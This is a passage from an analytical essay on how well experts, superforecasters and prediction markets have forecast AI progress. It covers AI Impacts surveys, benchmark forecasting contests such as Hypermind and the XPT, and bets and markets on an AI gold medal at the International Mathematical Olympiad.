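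The 2023 answers are three years old, and newer ones from this series are hard to find. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey, but it reworded many of the questions, so it doesn't fill the gap between 2016 and 2022. LEAP, a panel that answers repeated surveys, is the better source for current opinion. It last updated its timelines in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

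### From three answers to one curve

Half of the respondents are given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate the number of years until the milestone is that likely. The other half are given three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached within each.

The analysts then turn each person's three points into a full curve F(t), the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. They use the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ:

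F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k)θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each person, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimise the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² over the three points. Someone who gave the median 2023 answers about all tasks would have said 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives 10.2%, 50% and 88.4% at those dates.

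The last step is to average everyone's curves for each year and find when the average reaches 50%. The result can differ from the average of people's 50% dates. Suppose one person's curve reaches 50% after 10 years and another's after 100, both with k = 1. The average curve reaches 50% after 26 years, not 55, because the first person's curve is already at about 84% by then. It takes 232 years to reach 90%, because that depends almost entirely on the second person's curve. Pooled 50% dates therefore lean towards short timelines, and pooled 90% dates lean towards long ones.

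Averaging the dates themselves would not produce a useful forecast. Some respondents write "never", which the analysts code as 100 million years, and the mean time given for a 50% chance of automating all occupations is 784,000 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis with other choices at each step. The original analysis fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points, but a gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't match every set of three points and sometimes misses one badly. One respondent gave 90% at 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Using curves that match all three points exactly barely changed the pooled result, presumably because most of the original fits were decent. Taking the median curve instead of the mean changed the result a lot. With the mean, the pooled probability of automating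 all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski prefers the median but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

### How the pooled dates moved

| Round | All tasks, 10% | All tasks, 50% | All occupations, 10% | All occupations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in just over a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that second period. Adding new venues doesn't explain the change, since respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the others.

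The forecasts for single tasks moved far less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. It's odd that the forecast for "every task" moved thirteen times as far. Perhaps the new chatbots changed researchers' views of the hardest tasks, most of which aren't on the list. Or perhaps answers about "every task" reflect the general mood, and that mood had changed.

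Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one. Some of this shift is an artefact, because AI Impacts keeps asking about every task, including any that AI systems have already done, and the fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey. A task that the 2016 respondents expected by 2020 therefore has to get a later date in the 2023 survey, even if an AI system did it in 2019.

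### The 2016 tasks, ten years on

Grace and colleagues hoped that the milestones due within a decade would show how reliable the experts were. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasting of general AI lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and these tasks are about the closest thing available. But nobody was appointed to decide whether each task had been achieved. The table lists ten of the 32 tasks, all with well-known attempts, so it probably makes machines look more successful than the full list would.

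| Task | Pooled 50% date | Notable attempt | Objection to counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Yearly contest between programs | Humans went on winning after 2019 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker (2019) | Players restarted each hand with equal chips, unlike in a tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | SpeedFolding folded 30–40 garments an hour (2022) | Much too slow |
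| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players (2019) | It read game data, not a video of the screen, and 99.8% isn't the best |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 2024 | Microsoft matched professionals on phone calls (2016) | The task includes noise and varied accents |
| Write simple Python code, such as quicksort | 2024 | Codex (2021) | It had seen many such programs in training |
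| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 games (2020) | There are more than 57 Atari games |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam (2023) | The essay must also pass plagiarism detectors |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120; the best human scored 90 (2025) | It took the paper a year after the contest |
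| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose them | 2059 | AI systems proved major theorems (2026) | "Routinely", and humans often chose the problem |

How accurate the near-term forecasts were depends on how strictly one reads the tasks. Someone who accepts Pluribus, AlphaStar, Microsoft's transcription, Codex, Agent57 and GPT-4 would conclude that six of the eight tasks due by 2026 were achieved early, mostly by three to eight years. A strict judge could reject nearly all of those dates. I would accept Agent57 and GPT-4, since the objections to them have little to do with ability, but reject AlphaStar, since playing from video of the screen was part of what made the task hard. The definition of feasibility adds to the problem, because a demonstration proves that a task was feasible, but if no robot folds laundry quickly, a defender of the forecast can always reply that no big lab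 really tried.

On either reading, the physical task came late and the respondents were wrong about mathematics by 25 years, a gap too large to be explained by uncertainty about when DeepSeekMath-V2 took the exam. In 2016, respondents could extrapolate from published scores for Atari and speech, but progress on this kind of mathematics was hard to measure, so they had no trend to extend.

The 2023 respondents had seen much more progress in AI but still put the hardest mathematics too late. Their forecast for the Putnam contest moved to within ten years. However, the first version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives 22 years for publishable theorems and 27, or about 2050, for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November 2026, three years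 after the survey. The question required the AI system to work without further human input, so its exact wording matters here too. Respondents also expected it to take 19 years before an AI system could carry out a study and write a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference. In March 2025 a paper by Sakana AI's automated system passed peer review for a workshop at one of the surveyed conferences, though workshops have lower standards for acceptance than the main programme.

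### Same milestone, different dates

AI Impacts deliberately asks about the same milestone in different ways. Respondents asked to name a year give much earlier forecasts than those asked to name a probability. In 2023, the median respondent in the first group gave machines a 50% chance of doing all tasks within 20 years. In the second group, the median probability was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After fitting and averaging, the pooled dates were 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

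Answers to both versions are points on the same probability curve, and AI Impacts assigned people to the versions at random, so differences between the researchers don't explain the gap. The gap also appeared in 2016. In a regression that controlled for region, seniority and citations, forecasts were about 29% shorter when respondents had to name a year. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the published dates give them equal weight.

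The forecast dates for tasks and occupations are even further apart, at 2047 and 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but in all three published rounds it was more than sixty years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents give later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they suggest some explanations. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that they think will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest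 job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations. Respondents may also be estimating when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to.

Respondents also estimated how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they entered it. Extrapolating those rates of progress linearly gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the question about tasks but far below the 93 years from the question about occupations.

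Most respondents probably don't have a date already in mind when they answer. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when machines would reach this level. The rest were probably working out an answer on the spot, and the numbers printed in the question are an obvious place to start. Someone who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may feel that a cautious expert should give a low probability for the first date and leave room to raise it for the later ones.

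Yet the same question, put to different researchers, gave a pooled date of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. In 2023 the groups from the old and new venues differed by about three months on all tasks. So the surveys give repeatable measurements of how this population responds to this wording, which makes them useful for tracking changes in opinion, such as the jump after ChatGPT. They don't establish 2047 as the field's estimate of when machines will do everything, because an equally reasonable wording would have produced a date decades away.

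The narrow error bands on the published charts show only how much the average would vary with another sample of researchers. They don't account for this problem, and a larger sample makes them narrower. Individual answers vary far more. When Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations answers, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which came from the question about tasks. He proposes pooling the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling prevents cherry-picking, but the 2073 date is a compromise between two groups who gave very different answers, and it would change if AI Impacts added a third wording.

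### Who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't take part in its survey, and their views may differ from those of the respondents. AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey this large. Its staff paid each respondent $50, sent several reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

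The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Researchers who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply, and they expected machines to do all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share of the sample from about 39% to 46% and make the pooled date less than a year earlier, a change far smaller than the framing effects.

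The shortage of industry researchers worries me more. They are the most likely to have seen unpublished systems, and the Go match showed how much that can matter. Grace and colleagues found that most of the background characteristics they checked had no statistically significant link to respondents' answers, but working in industry is a crude proxy for working at one of the few companies with the strongest models.

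### Experts on AI, not on forecasting

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents have no known skill at forecasting. They take the wide disagreement and the framing effects as signs that these experts aren't accurate forecasters across the range of questions. But they argue that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that governments have to act on somebody's guess. AI Impacts adds that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of policymakers.

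The second argument seems right to me, though limited. The argument from averaging is weaker, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. The 2016 forecasts for the Putnam contest came from 45 people, and asking 4,500 would very probably not have made the predicted date 25 years earlier.

Respondents also judge work far from their own. AI Impacts assigns tasks at random, so a specialist in computer vision may get questions about theorems, laundry and pop songs. Grace and colleagues answered a version of this objection by citing a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Its median date for human-level machines was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts, close to the date from their own respondents. They conceded that specialists might still differ on other questions. The 2023 round also compared respondents from different venues on single tasks, and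 the two groups' dates for publishable theorems were less than a month apart. But machine-learning researchers would also agree if they all underestimated progress in mathematics for the same reason.

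## Exam benchmarks in the forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022

The respondents to AI Impacts' surveys knew machine learning but had no known skill at forecasting. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest for people with forecasting experience but no known expertise in machine learning. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities, and asked them to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. A year later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and domain experts about two of the same benchmarks. Test scores are harder to dispute than whether an AI can fold laundry or write a history essay, so these contests are a cleaner check on the forecasters.

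### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, with no answer options to choose from. Steinhardt's group had released it earlier in 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of the problems. The group found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and thought that substantial progress would require better algorithms if that trend continued. At least one person told them that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond current systems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested vision. In Something Something v2, a system must recognise actions in videos, and in adversarial CIFAR-10 it must classify images altered to fool it.

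Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

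The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible interval, the range it thought 90% likely to contain the score. On MATH, many forecasters had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The crowd's central forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 21%, 31% and 52%, so the best system in 2022 scored roughly what the crowd had expected for 2025. Steinhardt had found the 52% forecast surprisingly high.

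### A jump on the last day

The MATH result came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which had extra training on mathematical text. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, apparently by coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

The size of the jump is easier to judge in log-odds, where going from 7% to 13% is a larger step than going from 50% to 56%. The crowd expected the best score to rise from 6.9% in 2021 to 52% in 2025, a gain of about 0.67 a year. Minerva gained 2.6 at once. Over the following year the best score rose to 69.6%, a gain of 0.8, which is close to the pace the crowd had expected. The forecasters' estimate of progress in an ordinary year was therefore reasonable, but they gave almost no probability to a much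 larger jump. They could have kept a median near 13% and still put far more probability on scores above 40%.

Forecasters had some reason to expect a jump in MATH scores. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its first paper. Scores in mathematics can also jump because many problems need both arithmetic and elementary algebra, and a model that becomes reliable at both can suddenly finish them. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. The commenter thought that even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that he was writing with hindsight.

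### Pay, software and skill

Steinhardt considered whether the contest had produced poor forecasts. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 for each of its 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and the best forecasters may have stayed away.

The software limit may have contributed to the miss on MMLU. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who came 70th out of 146 in the contest according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, thought there was about a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% confident that Minerva's score on MATH would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

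Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The group used software without the limit. Minerva's score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, which means the group had given about a one-in-four chance that any system would do better than that by 2026.

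Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. His evidence was his surprise at the crowd's optimism and his impression that he expected faster progress than his colleagues did.

### The second year

On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compared them with the forecasts on Metaculus that day and on Hypermind four weeks later. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Metaculus users had expected slightly more progress than he had, and he judged their forecasts a little better overall than his own.

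The Hypermind crowd did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. In July its median was 72.5%, a gain of 5 points when the real gain was 19. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. A participant suggested that Hypermind's traders were less informed and that its display of current scores had drawn their guesses downwards. The same person wondered whether some users had left their 2021 forecasts unchanged. (This participant had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result months before the public, so the crowd lost its best-informed member.)

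Steinhardt based his MATH forecast partly on a list of possible improvements, a method that doesn't need a long series of past scores. He thought that fine-tuning on more data might add 5 points, better prompting 3 to 5, and a better way to choose among a model's attempts perhaps 8. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, since not all of these improvements would necessarily happen. By his count, the actual gain was 18 points. He attributed about 8 of them to training the model on step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva.

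Researchers found a better way to choose among attempts, which added about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the benchmark's rules excluded. With those points, the score would have been close to 80%. This may be why the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had a median of 76.3% by June 2023, well above the official result. The rule on training data moved the outcome from the top of the crowd's middle range (70.7% to 79.5%) to just below it.

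Two benchmarks are too few to rank forecasters confidently, and Steinhardt's ranking included himself. The better forecasts of the second year were also made after Minerva, when forecasters already knew that language models could solve half of MATH. The domain was therefore much less new to them than it had been in 2021.

### How the XPT worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. The questions in that tournament and on Good Judgment Open were largely geopolitical.

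Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

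Many questions concerned disasters by 2100, and forecasters could not be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. The organisers therefore paid for accuracy on nearer events, for arguments that persuaded other participants, and for correct guesses of what others would answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that earlier experiments had supported the last method, called reciprocal scoring. Its weakness in a new domain is that it rewards forecasters for predicting the group's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

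The tournament had less expert input than the headcount suggests. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. In the figures that the Forecasting Research Institute published, only five AI experts forecast when AI would reach general human-level ability, so the expert medians on other AI questions may also come from very few people. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a fraction of the participants. He also thought that 59 questions were too many to debate in enough depth.

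### Three benchmark results

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 questions. Three were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
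| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the real one. If so, a calibrated forecaster would see a figure of 20% or lower on one question in five, so the experts' 21.4% on MATH is not unusual. The fact that all three results were on the high side is more informative. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would see three figures of 20.1% or lower, as the superforecasters did, less than 1% of the time, and three of 43.5% or lower, as the experts did, about 8% of the time.

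But the same advances in language models raised all three scores. Counted as one event, the superforecasters' miss is one that a calibrated forecaster would make perhaps one time in ten. The benchmarks alone are therefore moderate evidence against the superforecasters and weak evidence against the experts. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which is harder to attribute to bad luck.

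Some of the gap between the groups came from the superforecasters missing the news of Minerva's result. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva and may have run out of time to take it into account, while the experts may already have known about it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts by October, but not enough, even though at least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The two groups' forecasts for 2030 on the same three benchmarks hardly differed, so the superforecasters apparently expected similar progress to take longer.

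Forecasters also sometimes overestimated progress. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) covered the harder QuALITY questions. The community forecast was 80.6%, but the result at the start of 2025 was 69.7%. Models may have been capable of a higher score, since a score counts only if someone runs the test and publishes the result. Steinhardt similarly noticed that nobody had formally documented several improvements that would probably have raised the MMLU score.

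### Why expecting little change failed

Superforecasters have good reason to expect little change. A typical geopolitical question asks whether a leader will fall or a war will start within a few months, and usually neither happens. Suppose 5 out of 100 such events occur. A forecaster who says 5% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.048, while one who gives more weight to the headlines and says 20% every time gets 0.070, which is worse because lower scores are better. Forecasters who get years of feedback like this learn to discount dramatic predictions.

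The habit of favoring the status quo works when current conditions tend to persist. In AI, growth was more persistent than any particular level of performance. Companies were spending more on each generation of models and finding better ways to train them, and if that continued, scores would change a lot. A forecaster who treated the latest score as the status quo was in effect predicting that this process would slow down.

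XPT participants did predict a slowdown. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of growth in spending on the largest training runs with figures from the research group Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected growth of 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch used 34% to 91%. Over eight years, 11% annual growth multiplies spending by 2.3 and 34% multiplies it by 10. Some teams argued that large companies were cutting costs, or that a shortage of training data would keep models small. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten noted that a 2023 leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

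Participants also chose an unhelpful base rate. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments in AI. The record of other benchmarks was a better guide to MATH scores than the field's long history of broken promises about human-level machines, which is more relevant to new promises of that kind. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get close to the maximum score. Forecasters had fewer examples of this in 2022, though LAMBADA was already one.

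Forecasters who underestimate progress can do so again after a surprise, by accepting the new score but expecting little further change. The Hypermind crowd seems to have done this on MMLU in 2022, when it expected only a small gain in the following year despite having just seen a result far above its forecast.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The XPT forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

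So the participants weren't pessimistic about technology or attached to the status quo on every subject. A rule such as "assume technology will move faster than the crowd thinks" would have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse. One likely reason is that a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by releasing a single model, while cheap hydrogen and carbon capture require many companies to finance and build physical plants. Forecasters could have considered this in 2022 without knowing about Minerva.

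The climate results also weaken the case for relying on the AI experts. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts for MATH and MMLU may reflect a better understanding of language models or a tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own field. Two climate questions and a few related AI questions aren't enough to tell which.

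### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the 3rd percentile. These results are averages over many subjects, so the experts could still have done better on AI.

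The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a large gain. But the median still underestimated AI progress, because most participants had underestimated it.

Individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. The median forecast was probably a little better than predicting no change but did not beat trend extrapolation. This is partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. These results do not show that trend extrapolation is the best method for a new AI domain. Someone who used it on MATH in early 2022, when the best score was stuck near 7%, would have predicted little change.

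### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The organisers also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions gave little reason to favour either view, because its correlations with forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero. Only a few of the questions were about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

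Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite the payments for persuasion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, especially on questions about the distant future, where the risk of an embarrassing score was small.

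In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed more sharply about AI. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Karger about the study in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and said how the answers to various questions about outcomes by 2030 would change their minds. The answer to the most informative question would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

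## The gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The XPT superforecasters' 2.3% was one of many forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Before the contest of July 2025, two well-known commentators on AI had bet on it, Metaculus users had predicted its date, and traders had priced it on three betting sites. The probabilities ranged from 2% to 85%, partly because of timing and partly because the contracts didn't all describe the same event.

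Olympiad contestants write proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Gold medals go to roughly the top 8% of contestants, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, so the threshold depends on how well the students do. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required five. The threshold was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). An AI system could therefore miss gold one year and win it the next without improving.

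### Eight per cent against sixteen

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, were arguing about how abruptly AI would advance. They looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and chose the Olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by the 2025 contest at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

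Christiano recalled in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had first thought 2025 was out of reach. Within a week he raised his forecast to 8%, without any news about AI, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, but that a more traditional theorem prover might manage geometry, some kinds of algebra and the two easiest problems. He reckoned that would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. An Olympiad silver medallist replied that in 2015 the five easiest problems had all been of types that might suit a specialised program, which could have scored 35 without making any progress on the sixth.

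Christiano proposed that a gold medal should earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, the difference between their base-2 logarithmic scores, log₂(0.16/0.08). Without a gold medal, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. He added that onlookers could reasonably choose not to update much, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

### Other forecasts from 2022 and 2023

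Domain experts in the XPT gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure. The Forecasting Research Institute compared this with the three benchmark results from the same tournament. Across all four outcomes, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Both groups gave the Olympiad the lowest probability of the four.

Metaculus users' median date for an AI winning the gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, according to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025). Google published Minerva's result on MATH during that year. By July 2023, the median had moved only to 2028.

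A few people were more confident. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records an even-odds bet made in early 2023, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 50%. One commenter put the chance at 30–35%, but only for a system that hadn't trained on earlier contest problems. Others replied that human contestants practise on those problems too.

In 2022, Manifold, where people mostly trade with play money, opened a market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet. The price began oddly high. One trader bet it down from 58% to 40% and considered the trade a bargain, but complained that the money would be locked up for years.

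### From silver to the eve of the contest

On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points, which was a silver-medal score. Human experts had first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check line by line. The systems then needed two to three days.

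One of the four was problem 6, which almost no student solved. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but problem 6 didn't count as the hardest under a rule he had written in advance. Under that rule, the hardest was problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3.

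Manifold's market rose by 20 percentage points around a leaked report of the result and by 30 around the announcement, though the two rises may overlap. A commenter that day quoted a probability of 69%, which suggests that the market had been between about 20% and 40% before the news. By early 2025 it had reached 81–85%.

The price then fell by about half. It was 45% shortly before the 2025 contest and around 40% just before the first company announced its result, according to a comment in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. Little time was left, and the public evidence was discouraging. In March, leading language models had scored under 5% on the US olympiad, which has the same format. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% a few weeks later, still far from gold. Google had also published very little about AlphaProof since its silver-level score.

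Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, writing just before the contest, was more optimistic than the market. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. He expected less from language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a truly creative solution.

### Two gold-level scores in July 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs for the company, and the Olympiad's own graders were not involved.

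Google announced the same score two days later, and its result was better verified. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Olympiad coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed the 35 points. The organisers did not check the model or how Google ran it. Google says the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

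Terence Tao, a mathematician and Fields medallist, warned against comparing such results with one another or with the students' scores unless the companies disclose their methods beforehand. A team that can work together, or submit only its best attempts, may do far better than the same people under exam conditions. His warning matters more for ranking OpenAI against Google than for a forecast about whether any AI system would reach the threshold, since anyone could read Google's proofs.

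Burnham correctly predicted the gold medal but was wrong about the kind of system that would win it. Both companies used general language models, and both models solved problem 3. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, had also made an incorrect forecast. In 2021, as a doctoral student of Jacob Steinhardt's, he predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark in July 2025 would be 30%, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

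### The contracts, clause by clause

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was a second play-money market, covering only the 2025 contest. Real-money traders could use Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* or a Polymarket contract. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists the rules and trades for the Polymarket contract. The rules differed across these markets despite the similar titles.

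| Contract | Deadline | Time limit | Proofs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | AI built before the 2025 contest | 4.5 hours a day | Formal or informal | Christiano or Yudkowsky |
| Manifold, 2025 only | Result reported within a month | 4.5 hours a day | Formal or informal | Reliable publications |
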